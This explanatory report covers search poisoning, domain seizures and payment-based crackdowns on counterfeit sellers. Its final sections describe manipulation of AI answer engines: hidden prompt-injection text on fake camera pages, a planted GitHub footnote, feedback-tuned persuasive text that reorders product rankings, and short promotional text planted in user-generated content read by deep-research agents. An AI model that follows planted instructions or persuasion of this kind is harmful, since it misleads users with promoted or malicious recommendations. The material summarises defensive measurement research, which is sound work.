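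Brand owners usually hire a specialist to seize domains. Wang and colleagues studied two of these specialists, the law firm Greer, Burns & Crain and the company SMGPA, using their court papers and the notices that replaced the seized stores.

| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Brands represented | 17 | 11 |
| Court cases | 69 | 47 |
| Domains seized, 2012–2014 | 31,819 | 8,056 |
| Seized stores that appeared in the study's search results | 214 | 76 |
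| Average time a store had been up before seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
| Seized stores whose visitors were soon going to a new store | 130 | 57 |
| Average time until then | 7 days | 15 days |
| New stores that the firm later seized too | 59 | 22 |

Despite the seizure of almost 40,000 domains, the 290 seized stores that the researchers came across were only 3.9% of the stores they saw. In a note on a corrected version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say that they found seizures by following poisoned search results and don't expect this to reveal every seized domain, so the real share may have been higher. They came across 47 of the 50 cases that Greer, Burns & Crain brought during the study, but they may have missed many domains within each case.

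The gap between 40,000 and 290 is partly due to timing, because the court papers go back to early 2012 and the searches cover only eight months. But many of the seized domains may never have ranked well in search results. The firms seizing domains filed in bulk, with hundreds or thousands of names at a time. Most brands waited months between rounds, though Uggs and Chanel went to court about every two weeks.

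One seizure is the study's best evidence of cause and effect. On 9 February 2014, a British Abercrombie store lost its domain, and its orders dropped immediately. Three other stores promoted by the same campaign kept their domains, and their orders stayed steady. They are a rough comparison group, since a general problem with the campaign's rankings would probably have affected them too. This is only one store, but the seizure almost certainly caused the drop.

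The campaign pointed its doorways at a new domain within 24 hours. Most of the others in the table took longer, but even a week's closure does little damage. A store that sells for 60 days, closes for 7 and reopens under another name is still open about 90% of the time. Each seizure also costs the brand much more than the counterfeiter spends on a new domain.

Some criminals switched domains before the old one was seized. The operators of the fake Chanel store moved it to a second domain at the end of June 2014, and by the time the first was seized on 11 July, the doorways no longer led to it. Wang and colleagues can't be sure that the move was a precaution, but it protected the store from the seizure.

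Seizing the doorways would force the criminal to rebuild the rankings as well, but there were far more doorways than stores, and many belonged to innocent people whose sites had been hacked. A brand that seized a dentist's domain, for example, could be liable for the damage.

### Getting hacked sites cleaned up

The alternative is to persuade the dentist to remove the criminal's code. The criminal would then lose a site with a good reputation, which is harder to replace than a newly registered domain.

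Site owners often failed to remove GR's code. Wang, Savage and Voelker contacted nearly 70 of them about it, and seven removed it. The code's cloaking also hid the problem from owners who checked their own sites. More than half of the sites that were cleaned had been in the network for over two months, and 549 others were still in it when the study ended.

Google had more success because it could reach more owners and give them a reason to act. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied 760,935 hijackings between July 2014 and June 2015. Direct messages through Google's service for site owners worked best, browser warnings were a distant second, and labels in search results were least effective. This comparison isn't an experiment either, and people who sign up for such a service probably look after their sites better anyway.

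*Remedying Web Hijacking* reports that 80% of site owners who asked Google to lift a warning had properly cleaned their site before their first request. But many owners removed the criminal's pages without fixing the security hole that let the criminal in, and 12% of sites were hijacked again within 30 days.

Cleaning hacked sites faster may not reduce poisoning. In the pharmacy results, the median time that a hacked site kept redirecting fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013. If sites last half as long, a criminal needs to hack twice as many to keep the same number running. The number of hacked sites per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012. Leontiadis and colleagues interpret this as attackers replacing the sites they lost. That is reasonable, but the number could also have risen because the trade was growing or because popular website software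 had new flaws.

GR's operator could have worked much harder, but wasn't under enough pressure to run the business efficiently. A month after one update to the botnet's code, a third of the sites were still running older versions, which promoted out-of-date search terms. The network also kept sending links to sites that their owners had already cleaned. If the central server was lost, the code was designed to try a series of backup domains, but when the researchers looked up a year's worth of those domains, the operator hadn't registered any.

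### Hitting a whole campaign

The studies all advise against treating each page as a separate problem. Poisoned pages are numerous and cheap to make, but many of them depend on a small number of more expensive resources. Virus Bulletin's *Investigating the abuse of search engines to promote illicit online pharmacies* (2011) describes 7,000 infected machines that sent visitors to a few hundred pharmacies.

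GR's hacked sites formed a link farm that favoured a small group of them. In the autumn of 2011, about a dozen of some 600 sites received more than 100 links a day each, while most got fewer than ten. Wang, Savage and Voelker recommend blacklisting the favoured sites first, because they would bring in most of the visitors. The number of doorways would be a poor guide to a campaign's success. MOONKIS kept fake Beats headphones in the search results for months with only 95 doorways, while a rival selling the same product used 926.

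Leontiadis and colleagues suggest targeting the intermediate servers that collect visitors from many hacked sites and send them to pharmacies. These servers lasted a median of 86 days, compared with 34 for hacked sites, and only seven hosting networks regularly carried more than ten of them. None of the seven advertised to criminals. When one of them, an American cloud provider, apparently shut down the servers it hosted in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network. The hosts would therefore have to act together, which nobody had tried.

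John and colleagues describe a way to find a campaign's pages without visiting them. A script generates the pages, so their addresses share a pattern, and a search engine can look for a new pattern that appears on many unrelated sites. The patterns they derived from Bing's data in September 2010 mostly matched those from January 2011, so a search engine could have used a pattern for months, at least until attackers noticed and varied their addresses.

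These proposals are plausible, but none of the studies tested any of them. The closest thing to a test was the apparent blacklisting of the redirect server in 2010, after which the campaign continued.

The FBI's action against the fake antivirus industry in June 2011 was unrelated to search, but it is the only event that seems to have stopped a campaign for months. The industry's sellers were also having trouble processing card payments at the time. From July to October, the GR campaign still had pages in Google's results, but hardly any redirected visitors. Its operator later tried cut-price software, malware downloads and paid clicks, but never returned to the earlier level of activity.

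Wang, Savage and Voelker take this as evidence that cutting off a botnet's revenue works better than targeting its pages. The evidence covers only one botnet and one date, and Google had been flagging many of GR's pages in the same months, so the warning labels may have contributed. But GR had recovered from labels before. At the start of April 2011, most of its results already carried a Safe Browsing warning, yet its operators brought in a new set of sites and GR had its best ten days. After June, the operators had no product that paid as well, a problem they couldn't solve by adding new sites.

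### What has changed since

These measurements are at least ten years old, and Google's rules have since become broader. In March 2024 it extended its spam policies to cover mass-produced pages whose main purpose is to rank well in search results, whether a person or a machine writes them. It also banned buying an expired domain to exploit the old site's reputation and placing outside material on a trusted site to benefit from its ranking.

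The new rules would apply to someone who bought FanGauge's lapsed domain or had a language model write a thousand articles about overheating computers. They make less difference to doorways on hacked sites, because Google's policies already prohibited cloaking and hacked content. KEY and MOONKIS were breaking those policies in 2013, but they were protected because Google found few of their pages and took weeks to label those it found. A broader rule doesn't by itself help Google find more pages or label them faster.

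Search poisoning has survived. Chen and colleagues gathered black-hat pages from Google's results for their 2026 tests of answer engines. They were collecting test cases, so their work can't show whether such pages are more or less common than in 2014.

Criminals' move from selling counterfeit handbags to spreading infostealers should help Google in one respect, because a fake download qualifies for Safe Browsing's full-page warning, while a counterfeit store usually got a line of text. But a late warning helps less against an infostealer. Someone who orders a fake handbag can still dispute the charge after Google flags the store, but someone who has run the fake FanGauge has already lost their passwords.

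## Why did cutting off payments hurt more, and where did it fail?

The trouble that fake antivirus sellers had with card payments in 2011 fitted the argument in *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) that the bank would be the hardest part of a seller's business to replace. The study traced links in spam emails to the banks that took customers' money. It covered email instead of search, but email and search advertisers worked for the same sort of shop, and sometimes for the same one. GlavMed, whose affiliates mainly used search, also appeared in the spam.

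### From the link to the bank

From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam. Many were repeats, and most of the 18 million domain names were junk that one botnet sent out to clog blocklists. Their software visited domains that accounted for 98% of the links and recorded who had registered and hosted each site. The sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods or software used 69,002 domains, but only 45 affiliate programmes and store brands were behind them.

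To find the banks, the researchers had to buy things. They used a new prepaid Visa card each time, and the card company told them which bank had asked for the money. They attempted 120 purchases. The card issuer approved 76, 56 ended in a final charge, and 49 orders arrived.

Savage's account in ;login: describes how hard it was to arrange purchases from criminals. The university took at least a year to approve them. Most gift cards came with no record of the seller's bank, and the one suitable card, from a local supermarket, stopped working for foreign purchases after a change in US rules. A student finally cold-called card companies until one agreed to help.

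| Stage | Suppliers found | Share of the largest | Replacing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | More than 80 registrars | Almost 40% of domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | More than 450 networks | Just over 10% of web servers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Card payments | 13 banks | Over 60% | Days or weeks, plus fees and lost deposits |
| Delivery | 13 suppliers | Not measured | Probably easy |

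Three banks, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That share measures advertising rather than sales, because Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by how much spam promoted it. Programmes with a lot of spam but few customers therefore count for too much. The researchers also assumed that all of a programme's sites used the bank that their test orders had revealed. Still, there were only 13 banks in total, whatever the weighting.

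Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, and one Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the domains. Concentration alone therefore probably doesn't explain why pressure on a few banks worked better than pressure on a few registrars.

### Two attempts to cut off domains

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured what happened when registrars did act. In China, a .cn domain had cost as little as one yuan, or about 15 cents. In December 2009 the organisation that runs .cn started to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately and used up the stock they had. From mid-January they were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had registered .cn names, and the total volume of spam didn't change.

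In September 2010 the American registrar eNom took a more selective approach, agreeing to act against unlicensed pharmacies reported by LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had seen 1,223 of eNom's domains advertising pharmacies in spam, and by late January eNom had suspended 825 of them, or 67%. But those 825 were less than 6% of the 14,286 such domains they had seen in total.

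The reaction time was probably a bigger problem. All of these domains had appeared in spam by the end of October, and eNom suspended most of the 825 on 22 December. In an earlier study of one botnet, domains were in use for less than six days on average. If these were similar, most were already out of use when eNom suspended them.

Another hundred domains, all belonging to RX-Promotion, moved to a different registrar in late October, apparently to escape. Liu and colleagues suspect that spammers moved only the domains they had invested in, for instance by getting them to rank well in search results, because they could do without the rest.

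### What a seller loses with its bank

To take cards, a seller needs a merchant account with a bank, called the acquiring bank. This bank has to cover disputed charges if the seller disappears, so it is careful about whom it accepts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that a risky seller may pay 10% or more of each sale in fees, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. The account provider also commonly holds back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the seller can lose all the withheld money after a complaint.

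The holdback alone can be large. GlavMed took about $2 million a month, so on these terms its banks would have been holding between $600,000 and $1.2 million at any time, while replacing a seized domain would have cost it a few dollars.

Getting a new account also takes time. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find anyone willing to provide one in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the main study, and although many programmes changed banks, only one bank was new to the study. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because few people were putting pressure on the banks yet and the sellers had little reason to look for other banks.

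Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card charges from blacklisted acquiring banks, at least for certain kinds of goods. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. In the end, the pressure came through the card networks instead.

### The complaints campaign

In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, named counterfeit goods and unlawful sales of prescription drugs as examples of illegal transactions, and raised its fines. Brand owners, payment companies and a White House office had also agreed on a faster complaint process. A brand owner buys something from a fake shop and sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank that took the payment and tells it to deal with the seller or face a fine. A bank that keeps breaking the rules can lose the right to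 open merchant accounts.

McCoy and colleagues were already placing test orders when the complaints began, so they could observe the effect. Over two years they completed 429 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 programmes selling counterfeit software. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

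The next question is what the seller did then. McCoy and colleagues looked at accounts that had stopped taking payments and checked what happened to their next order from the same programme:

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | Software, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

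When someone complained, the seller usually lost its bank, but pharmacies usually stayed in business. They were no more likely to stop taking orders after a complaint than without one. Software sellers appeared more likely to stop, but that figure covers only six accounts, and some sellers may have refused an order because they recognised the researchers.

The evidence from the software sellers is stronger. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme it could find, and then about each new account the programmes opened. Until then, four banks had handled the orders for 13 programmes. The programmes tried 11 more banks, and refused orders became common. One of the original four, in Latvia, collapsed in a banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints weren't the only reason the programmes needed new banks. But the programme OEMPay told its affiliates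 that it was closing until it found new processing. One forum user mourned the end of the trade, and a week later another post said, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed."

This was a slight exaggeration, as at least two programmes kept their banks. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it was relentless. A bank had nothing to gain from a customer when every new account would soon bring a complaint and perhaps a fine.

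Pharmacies had more money, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Some prepared by keeping accounts at several banks. PharmCash lost two accounts after complaints, opened two more at the same banks, lost those too and moved to two banks in China. 33Drugs used four banks at once in the second half of 2011, so losing one would have cost it money without stopping its business.

Google (2015) counted disrupting payments for pharmacies and counterfeit software among the field's successes. It was describing its own academic partners' work, so its assessment adds little independent support.

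### How the sellers adapted

A complaint depends on a test purchase, so sellers tried to keep investigators from completing one. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm their orders. A few asked for a scan of a driving licence or credit card, and one asked for a prescription, which is unusual for an unlicensed pharmacy. Others rejected cards from particular issuers or accepted only existing customers.

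These precautions drove away real buyers. When one programme began asking new customers for photo ID, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. This is one person's forum post, but it's plausible, because few people buying Viagra discreetly will want to send in their driving licence. In the formula for a criminal's profit, the precaution lowers the conversion rate, c, even if no bank closes an account.

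Sellers could also get around the rules by changing what they sold. Only a brand's owner could complain that a shop was infringing it, so the two software programmes that survived had stopped selling the complaining company's products but still sold counterfeits of other companies'. Some pharmacies switched to generic drugs for the same reason, although many customers looking for Viagra wouldn't recognise the name sildenafil.

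Sellers also disguised their payments. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy orders had the correct code. By mid-2012, about 70% had a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements are fragile because the false code is itself a violation, so a bank can close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

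A few programmes tried to replace card payments with Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts PayPal and Bitcoin didn't save the software sellers, probably because their customers could easily find another shop that took Visa.

Later, other criminals began selling evasion as a service. McCoy, in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, describes "rogue payment facilitators" who sell card processing to counterfeit shops, and considers them essential to the shops' profits now that brand owners are complaining more. Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks* reports that these facilitators specialise in setting up shell companies and opening merchant accounts, and that they try to detect and block test purchases.

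Brand owners have kept complaining too. According to *RogueBlock*, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition's page about its complaints programme, the scheme has closed over 5,000 merchant accounts since 2012, affecting more than 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, so closing an account affects far more sites than seizing a single domain. But these are the coalition's own figures, and they don't show how many sellers came back under another name.

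### Fake antivirus and the chargeback limit

Fake antivirus sellers had a different problem, because the complaints were chargebacks from their own customers. The largest of the three sellers that Steigerwald and colleagues studied had so many chargebacks in March 2009 that its main payment processor froze its account for about a month. Afterwards the seller gave more refunds, and chargebacks fell.

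After adjusting for recent sales, the researchers estimated that an extra 100 chargebacks in a day went with roughly 60 to 120 extra refunds, depending on which of the three sellers was involved. They interpret this as sellers refunding just enough people to stay under their processors' limit on chargebacks, and suggest that a processor could use the pattern to spot fraud. But they had no records from honest companies, which might also refund more people when complaints increase.

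Sellers could afford to stay within the limit. Refunds and chargebacks together cost the largest seller about 11% of its $117 million in sales. Sellers also spread their sales over several merchant accounts, switching every 30 to 45 days so that none attracted attention. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one seller spent $6,000 to $7,000 a month on a support desk, which cost less than the disputes it prevented.

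Most victims never disputed the charge. Krebs on Security (2010) found that only 163 of 1,678 people caught in one wave of fake antivirus had done so. Some may have been embarrassed, and others may still have believed the program was protecting them, because the alarming messages stopped once they paid.

Processors also had reasons to ignore what the sellers were doing. They could earn close to 15% on each risky transaction, and one small processor knew what it was handling and advised the seller on how to sell more. All three sellers used ChronoPay, whose other customers included Electronic Arts and Greenpeace. Steigerwald and colleagues suggest that the card networks may have hesitated to drop a processor with so much legitimate business.

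### Four conditions for a working chokepoint

The successes and failures so far suggest that cutting off a supplier works when four things are true:

1. Few suppliers can provide what the criminals need.
2. A criminal who loses one needs a lot of time or money to replace it.
3. Some party is able to detect the abuse.
4. A rule makes that party act, or lets it force the supplier to act.

The campaign against counterfeit software met all four conditions. The software company could detect the abuse by buying a copy, and under Visa's rules its complaint threatened the bank. The .cn price rise failed because spammers could register many other cheap domains. The cases in between are harder to judge.

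Few banks will take a criminal's business, but the number can change. McCoy and colleagues found 30 over two years, compared with the 13 in *Click Trajectories*, though they placed far more orders over a longer period. The facilitators have since made it easier for shops without banking contacts to get accounts. If only a few facilitators are any good, they may be a better target than the shops. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) still treats the scarcity of ways to cash out as a general weakness of online fraud, but it relies on the same studies from the early 2010s, so it's weak evidence that the shortage has lasted.

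**Slow replacement.** Under the coalition's scheme, a seller who loses an account also goes into a database of terminated merchants shared across the financial industry. IACC (2023) says this makes it hard to get another account. A facilitator can get around the listing with a new shell company, unless the bank discovers who is behind it. Mastercard (2025) warns that fraudulent merchants exploit weak checks when acquiring banks take on new customers, then vanish after collecting payments.

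The threat of losing an account matters less to someone who plans to abandon it. GlavMed had many repeat customers and needed its banks for years. A fake shop that never ships anything can take money for a few weeks and leave before most disputes arrive. Chargebacks against the fake antivirus sellers took 11 to 24 days longer than refunds, on average. In *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts*, Hyman (2026) writes that business is booming for fake merchants. Hyman works for Mastercard, which has an interest in stressing the problem because it sells fraud checks to banks, but such merchants are also using Mastercard's own network.

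**Someone must be able to detect the abuse.** Investigators can detect a shop by making test purchases, and the shop can't hide from them without losing some customers. Outside the card networks, someone usually has to give the payment company a list of suspect accounts. For *ScamChatBot* (2024), a study of scammers who offer to recover people's social media accounts, researchers sent PayPal 743 email addresses that the scammers had given for payment. PayPal found accounts for 163 of them, linked about 41% of those to various kinds of fraud, and blocked 33 that behaved alike. PayPal could evidently recognise many of these accounts, but the exercise doesn't show how many it would have caught without the list.

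Card networks have unusually strong rules that make payment processors act. Two commissioners of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explain that processors must find out who a merchant is and what it sells, and check whether it is on a list of merchants the networks have excluded. Processors may also have to look at the merchant's chargeback rate. Even so, the software sellers escaped when they stopped selling one company's products, and ChronoPay may have been too useful to punish.

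Digital payment systems often offer victims less recourse than credit cards, according to *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024). If victims can't reverse a payment, the company that handled it has less reason to care who received it. Banks can still act quickly when they want to. The scambaiters (people who lead scammers on to gather information about them) interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) often report to banks first, because a bank can freeze an account or stop a transaction. But they also say that technical support scams, which resemble fake antivirus scams with a phone call added, are shifting towards cryptocurrency.

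### Cryptocurrency and malware that never sends a bill

Cryptocurrency doesn't remove every chokepoint. *Give and Take* (2024) examines scams that promise to multiply any cryptocurrency people send, and finds that at least 58% of victims paid from a centralised exchange, a company that holds customers' coins for them. Exchanges are in one respect a better chokepoint than the banks that handle card payments, because the victim chooses the exchange, so a scammer can't look for a more tolerant one as a pharmacy can with banks.

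The weak point is detection, because an exchange can block a payment only if it knows that the address belongs to a scammer before the customer sends the money. Scammers can create new addresses for free, so the list of known addresses is always out of date. By contrast, a merchant account connects thousands of sales to one seller and one bank, and takes at least days to replace.

An infostealer's victim never buys anything, so there isn't even a payment to stop. An investigator who downloaded the fake FanGauge as a test purchase would get a copy of the malware and perhaps the address of the server it reports to, but no merchant account.

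The evidence from pharmacies and counterfeit software therefore doesn't carry over to infostealers or cryptomining, even though the same poisoned search result could lead to any of them. A chokepoint for the fake FanGauge would have to be elsewhere in its value chain, such as the exchange where the thief turns stolen coins into ordinary money.

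## Does ordinary search spam still reach AI answers, and does text written for language models do better?

Infostealers don't ask their victims for payment, so the best chance to stop one may come before the victim reaches the download page. An answer engine can help by leaving that page out of its answer. In researchers' tests, ordinary search spam hardly ever got into the answers. Text written to appeal to language models did much better, but mostly in experiments where the model was certain to read it.

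### A thousand pages that ranked on Google

Chen and colleagues ran the largest test of ordinary spam. They collected the top 50 Google results for each of 11,800 queries and used software to pick out pages that relied on one of five techniques: semantic confusion, redirection, cloaking, keyword stuffing or link farms. They kept 200 pages for each technique, paired every page with the query they had used to find it, and named the collection SEO-Bench. Then they sent each paired query three times to each of nine answer engines, making 27,000 requests in all. They left out Google's AI Overviews because it didn't appear reliably enough to test.

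The researchers recorded where each page dropped out. If the engine answered without searching, they counted the attack as blocked at the understanding stage. If it searched but didn't fetch the page, retrieval had blocked it, and if it fetched the page but didn't cite it, summarizing had. Understanding blocked 15.7% of the attacks, retrieval blocked 98.2% of those that reached it, and summarizing blocked 85.2% of the remainder. Multiplying the shares that got past each stage gives:

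0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

About 0.22% of the attacks succeeded, which comes to roughly 60 citations over 27,000 requests. This is approximate because ChatGPT and Gemini don't reveal which pages they retrieve, so the retrieval figure comes from the other seven engines.

ChatGPT cited none of the 1,000 pages, but it searched for only about a quarter of the queries, or about 240. No successes in 240 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. The researchers read its replies to the other queries and found that 31% were refusals on safety grounds. In the remaining 69%, ChatGPT had mistaken a bare search phrase for a statement and answered from memory. That mistake wouldn't protect someone who asks a clear question, such as where to download FanGauge.

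Perplexity searched for nearly every query. By the same multiplication, it cited the spam page about 0.6% of the time.

Semantic confusion, which hides the promotion in copied text, was the most successful technique. On Komo, a small commercial engine, the retrieval stage filtered out 83.0% of these pages and the summarizing stage filtered out 73.5% of the rest, so as many as 4.5% may have reached the answer. Keyword stuffing failed on every engine.

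But the researchers' software identified semantic confusion less reliably than any other technique. When they checked 100 pages it had labelled as semantic confusion, 23 were something else. Some of the apparent successes may therefore have been ordinary pages worth citing.

### How much of this was the engines' doing?

The comparison is biased against Google because the researchers chose each page because it ranked on Google for one exact phrase, which makes Google's blocking rate zero. Many of the pages would probably have been missing from any other index, or from Google itself a month later. Running the same queries on Bing would have shown how much of the 99.78% is specific to answer engines.

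Chen and colleagues sent the engines' rewritten queries back to Google, and 98.16% of them failed to bring up the original spam page. Even tiny changes in wording cut the success rate to under 10%. This suggests that much of users' protection comes from query rewriting, which works because the spam pages fit a single phrase and doesn't require the engine to recognise them as spam.

The length of the lists also matters, because the spam came from anywhere in Google's top 50, while an answer engine may read only about ten pages. An engine that copied Google's ranking exactly and read the top ten would miss 80% of any pages spread evenly across the 50 places, whether spam or legitimate.

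The 99.78% also covers only one spam page per query, so an engine that skips that page in SEO-Bench may still cite a different one. In a separate test with queries for illicit goods and content, an average of 0.9% of all the links that the engines cited led to illicit sites. For ChatGPT, which had cited none of the SEO-Bench pages, it was 2.0%. These percentages don't apply to people looking for FanGauge, who aren't asking for anything illicit, but they show that an engine that blocks a known spam page can still cite illicit sites.

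Even with these caveats, ranking on Google is unlikely, by itself, to get a doorway page into an AI answer. AI engines also tend to link more to well-known domains. The share of ChatGPT's links that went to such domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This hurts a criminal who has just registered a FanGauge lookalike, but it could help one who has hacked a well-known site or can post comments on it.

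### Pages built for answer engines

In the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues built 450 websites, each promoting an invented brand of the same kind of product. Fifty were plain and fifty used semantic confusion. The other 350 used seven strategies aimed at answer engines, fifty sites per strategy. One strategy filled the page with guesses at the queries an engine would generate from the user's question, and another broke the text into shorter passages. The rest changed the headings, images, links, focus or question-and-answer format. The researchers asked each engine for a recommendation ten times and told it to look only at their own domain, so the test wouldn't contaminate real searches.

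The ChatGPT and Gemini models didn't open any of the pages, which leaves seven engines. For these, Chen and colleagues report each strategy's share of all successful appearances, not how often its pages succeeded. But the shares are precise enough to work back to probable counts. Perplexity's are all multiples of 12.5%, for instance, which fits a total of eight citations. These are the smallest counts that fit the published percentages:

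| Engine | Citations of any test page | Plain pages | Guessed queries | Shorter passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Komo | 41 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Khoj | 85 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Storm | 221 | 31 | 36 | 18 |
| Perplexica | 31 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT Researcher | 37 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Open WebUI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 423 | 51 | 72 | 95 |

Each kind of page had 3,500 chances to be cited (50 pages × 10 requests × 7 engines). If the counts are right, plain pages were cited 1.5% of the time, pages with guessed queries 2.1% and pages with shorter passages 2.7%.

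Chen and colleagues conclude that these two strategies doubled the rate of manipulation, which is true on several engines but not for all seven together. Shorter passages did worse than plain text on Storm, and guessed queries did not work on Perplexica. Extra subheadings were the best strategy on Khoj and Storm but barely helped on the other engines. Semantic confusion, which had done best in SEO-Bench, accounted for only two of the 423 citations. The researchers had inserted the promotion into unrelated news stories, which an engine was unlikely to use for a product recommendation.

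These rates would probably be lower on the open web, where a fake FanGauge page would have to compete with the developer's site, the download portals and the forum threads. In the study, every page the engines could choose from belonged to the researchers, so there was nothing better to recommend.

### When the model is certain to read the page

Many other experiments skip retrieval and test only what the model does with a page it has been given. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) did this with two commercial engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The researchers put up pages for invented cameras and added hidden text addressed to the model. This technique is called prompt injection because the text is written as an instruction, which the model may follow.

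When the researchers asked Bing to choose between real and invented cameras, it recommended the invented one 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it. It recommended the real cameras, from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, 57.9% of the time. In their requests, the researchers told Bing to search their own domain for the invented cameras, because those pages would never have ranked in an ordinary search.

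In a more natural test, they edited their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The page already ranked highly in searches for the laboratory, and they added a footnote claiming it was the only reliable source about their work. Both engines repeated the claim when asked a general question. This is closer to what a criminal could do with a hacked site, though few people compete to rank for the name of a university laboratory.

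The planted text could also promote a page other than the one it was on. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, but in 80% of the successes the answer didn't mention the page containing the text, so a user would have had trouble working out what had happened. Microsoft responded to the findings by building more protections, and both engines have since changed a great deal.

Later experiments have relied less on open instructions and more on persuasion. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 the top ten Amazon results for each of 3,000 products and tried to promote whichever item came last. Without added text, the models mostly kept Amazon's order, and the last item never reached the top five. The researchers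 then added text that resembled a shopper's reasoning or a customer review, and revised it according to how the model ranked the item. With the best strategy, the last item came first in 80.3% of trials.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, found much smaller effects when they compared 15 methods on the same 729 items. For a list of L items, they measured an item's gain as:

gain = (old rank − new rank) / (L − 1)

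The best method repeatedly revised its text using the model's rankings as feedback. It scored 0.179 on the main model, where a score of 1 means an item moved from last place to first. In a list of ten, 0.179 is a rise of about 1.6 places. The method moved 24% of items into first place. A single attempt at persuasive text, without feedback, scored 0.053 and moved 7% into first place.

Methods that used the model's internal workings did worst, apparently because the researchers tuned the text with one prompt and tested it with another. This is bad for defenders because criminals rarely have access to a commercial model's internals but can easily ask it questions and see what it recommends.

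Several differences could explain why Jin and colleagues got 80% and Nimase and colleagues 24%. Jin and colleagues always promoted the last item, which had the most room to rise, and revised the text using feedback from the same model that would rank it. Nimase and colleagues promoted every item in turn, shuffled each list ten times, and took the median rank, so one lucky order made little difference. They also used smaller models.

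The scoring method alone can produce a gap of this size. Nimase and colleagues scored the texts from an earlier method twice, first with that method's evaluation script and then with their own. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, although the texts and the model were the same.

### Does honest rewriting help?

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether website owners can get the same benefit without deceiving anyone, using harmless changes such as adding statistics and quotations or making the prose more fluent. It used over 1,900 queries in six areas, including retail products, news and general web questions, and measured how much earlier the answer cited a page after the change.

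Only three of 54 combinations of method and area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most effective change, adding a summary written for the model at the top of the page, raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places. Putting the same products first among the pages given to the model raised them by 2.77 places. For web questions, the gain was 0.10 places from the summary and 0.87 from the better position.

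This fits with Jin and colleagues' test, in which the models kept to Amazon's order. Knowing how to get a page to rank well is still valuable, because a high position in the search results carries over into the answer.

Nimase and colleagues tested many of the same harmless changes as Puerto and colleagues and found larger gains. On their main model, making all the changes at once moved 22% of items into first place. On GPT-4o-mini, which both groups used, it raised items by about 0.7 places in a list of ten, while Puerto and colleagues measured a gain of at most 0.18. One group asked the model to rank the whole list, and the other asked for the best five products or an answer with citations. The queries also differed, and neither group tested which of these differences mattered.

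Puerto and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank as more pages adopted the same method, since one page can move up only if another moves down. Nestaas and colleagues found a similar problem with deliberate manipulation. When several sellers planted hidden text at once, each still had a reason to do it, but they all got fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, tested through Perplexity, often made no recommendation. That risk might discourage a legitimate company, but it matters less to a criminal who plans to abandon the site in a month.

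### A comment on someone else's page

A criminal can avoid much of the problem of getting retrieved by adding text to a page that answer engines already fetch. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents are answer engines that run many searches and write a long report, and user-generated content is whatever visitors post on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

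The researchers asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel a subscription. User-generated pages made up 17–23% of those the agents retrieved, and the same few came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared a particular set of products.

Zhang and colleagues didn't post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the snippet from the most frequently retrieved user-generated page on each topic. They then calculated:

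chance of a mention = chance of retrieval × chance of a mention once retrieved

The agent Co-STORM mentioned the invented name in about 31% of its reports (60.6% × 50.6%), and the other two agents did so in 37% and 22% of theirs. The researchers also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, three of which ended with a longer planted passage. The planted text was less than 4% of what the agents read, but they still mentioned the name in 18–31% of reports.

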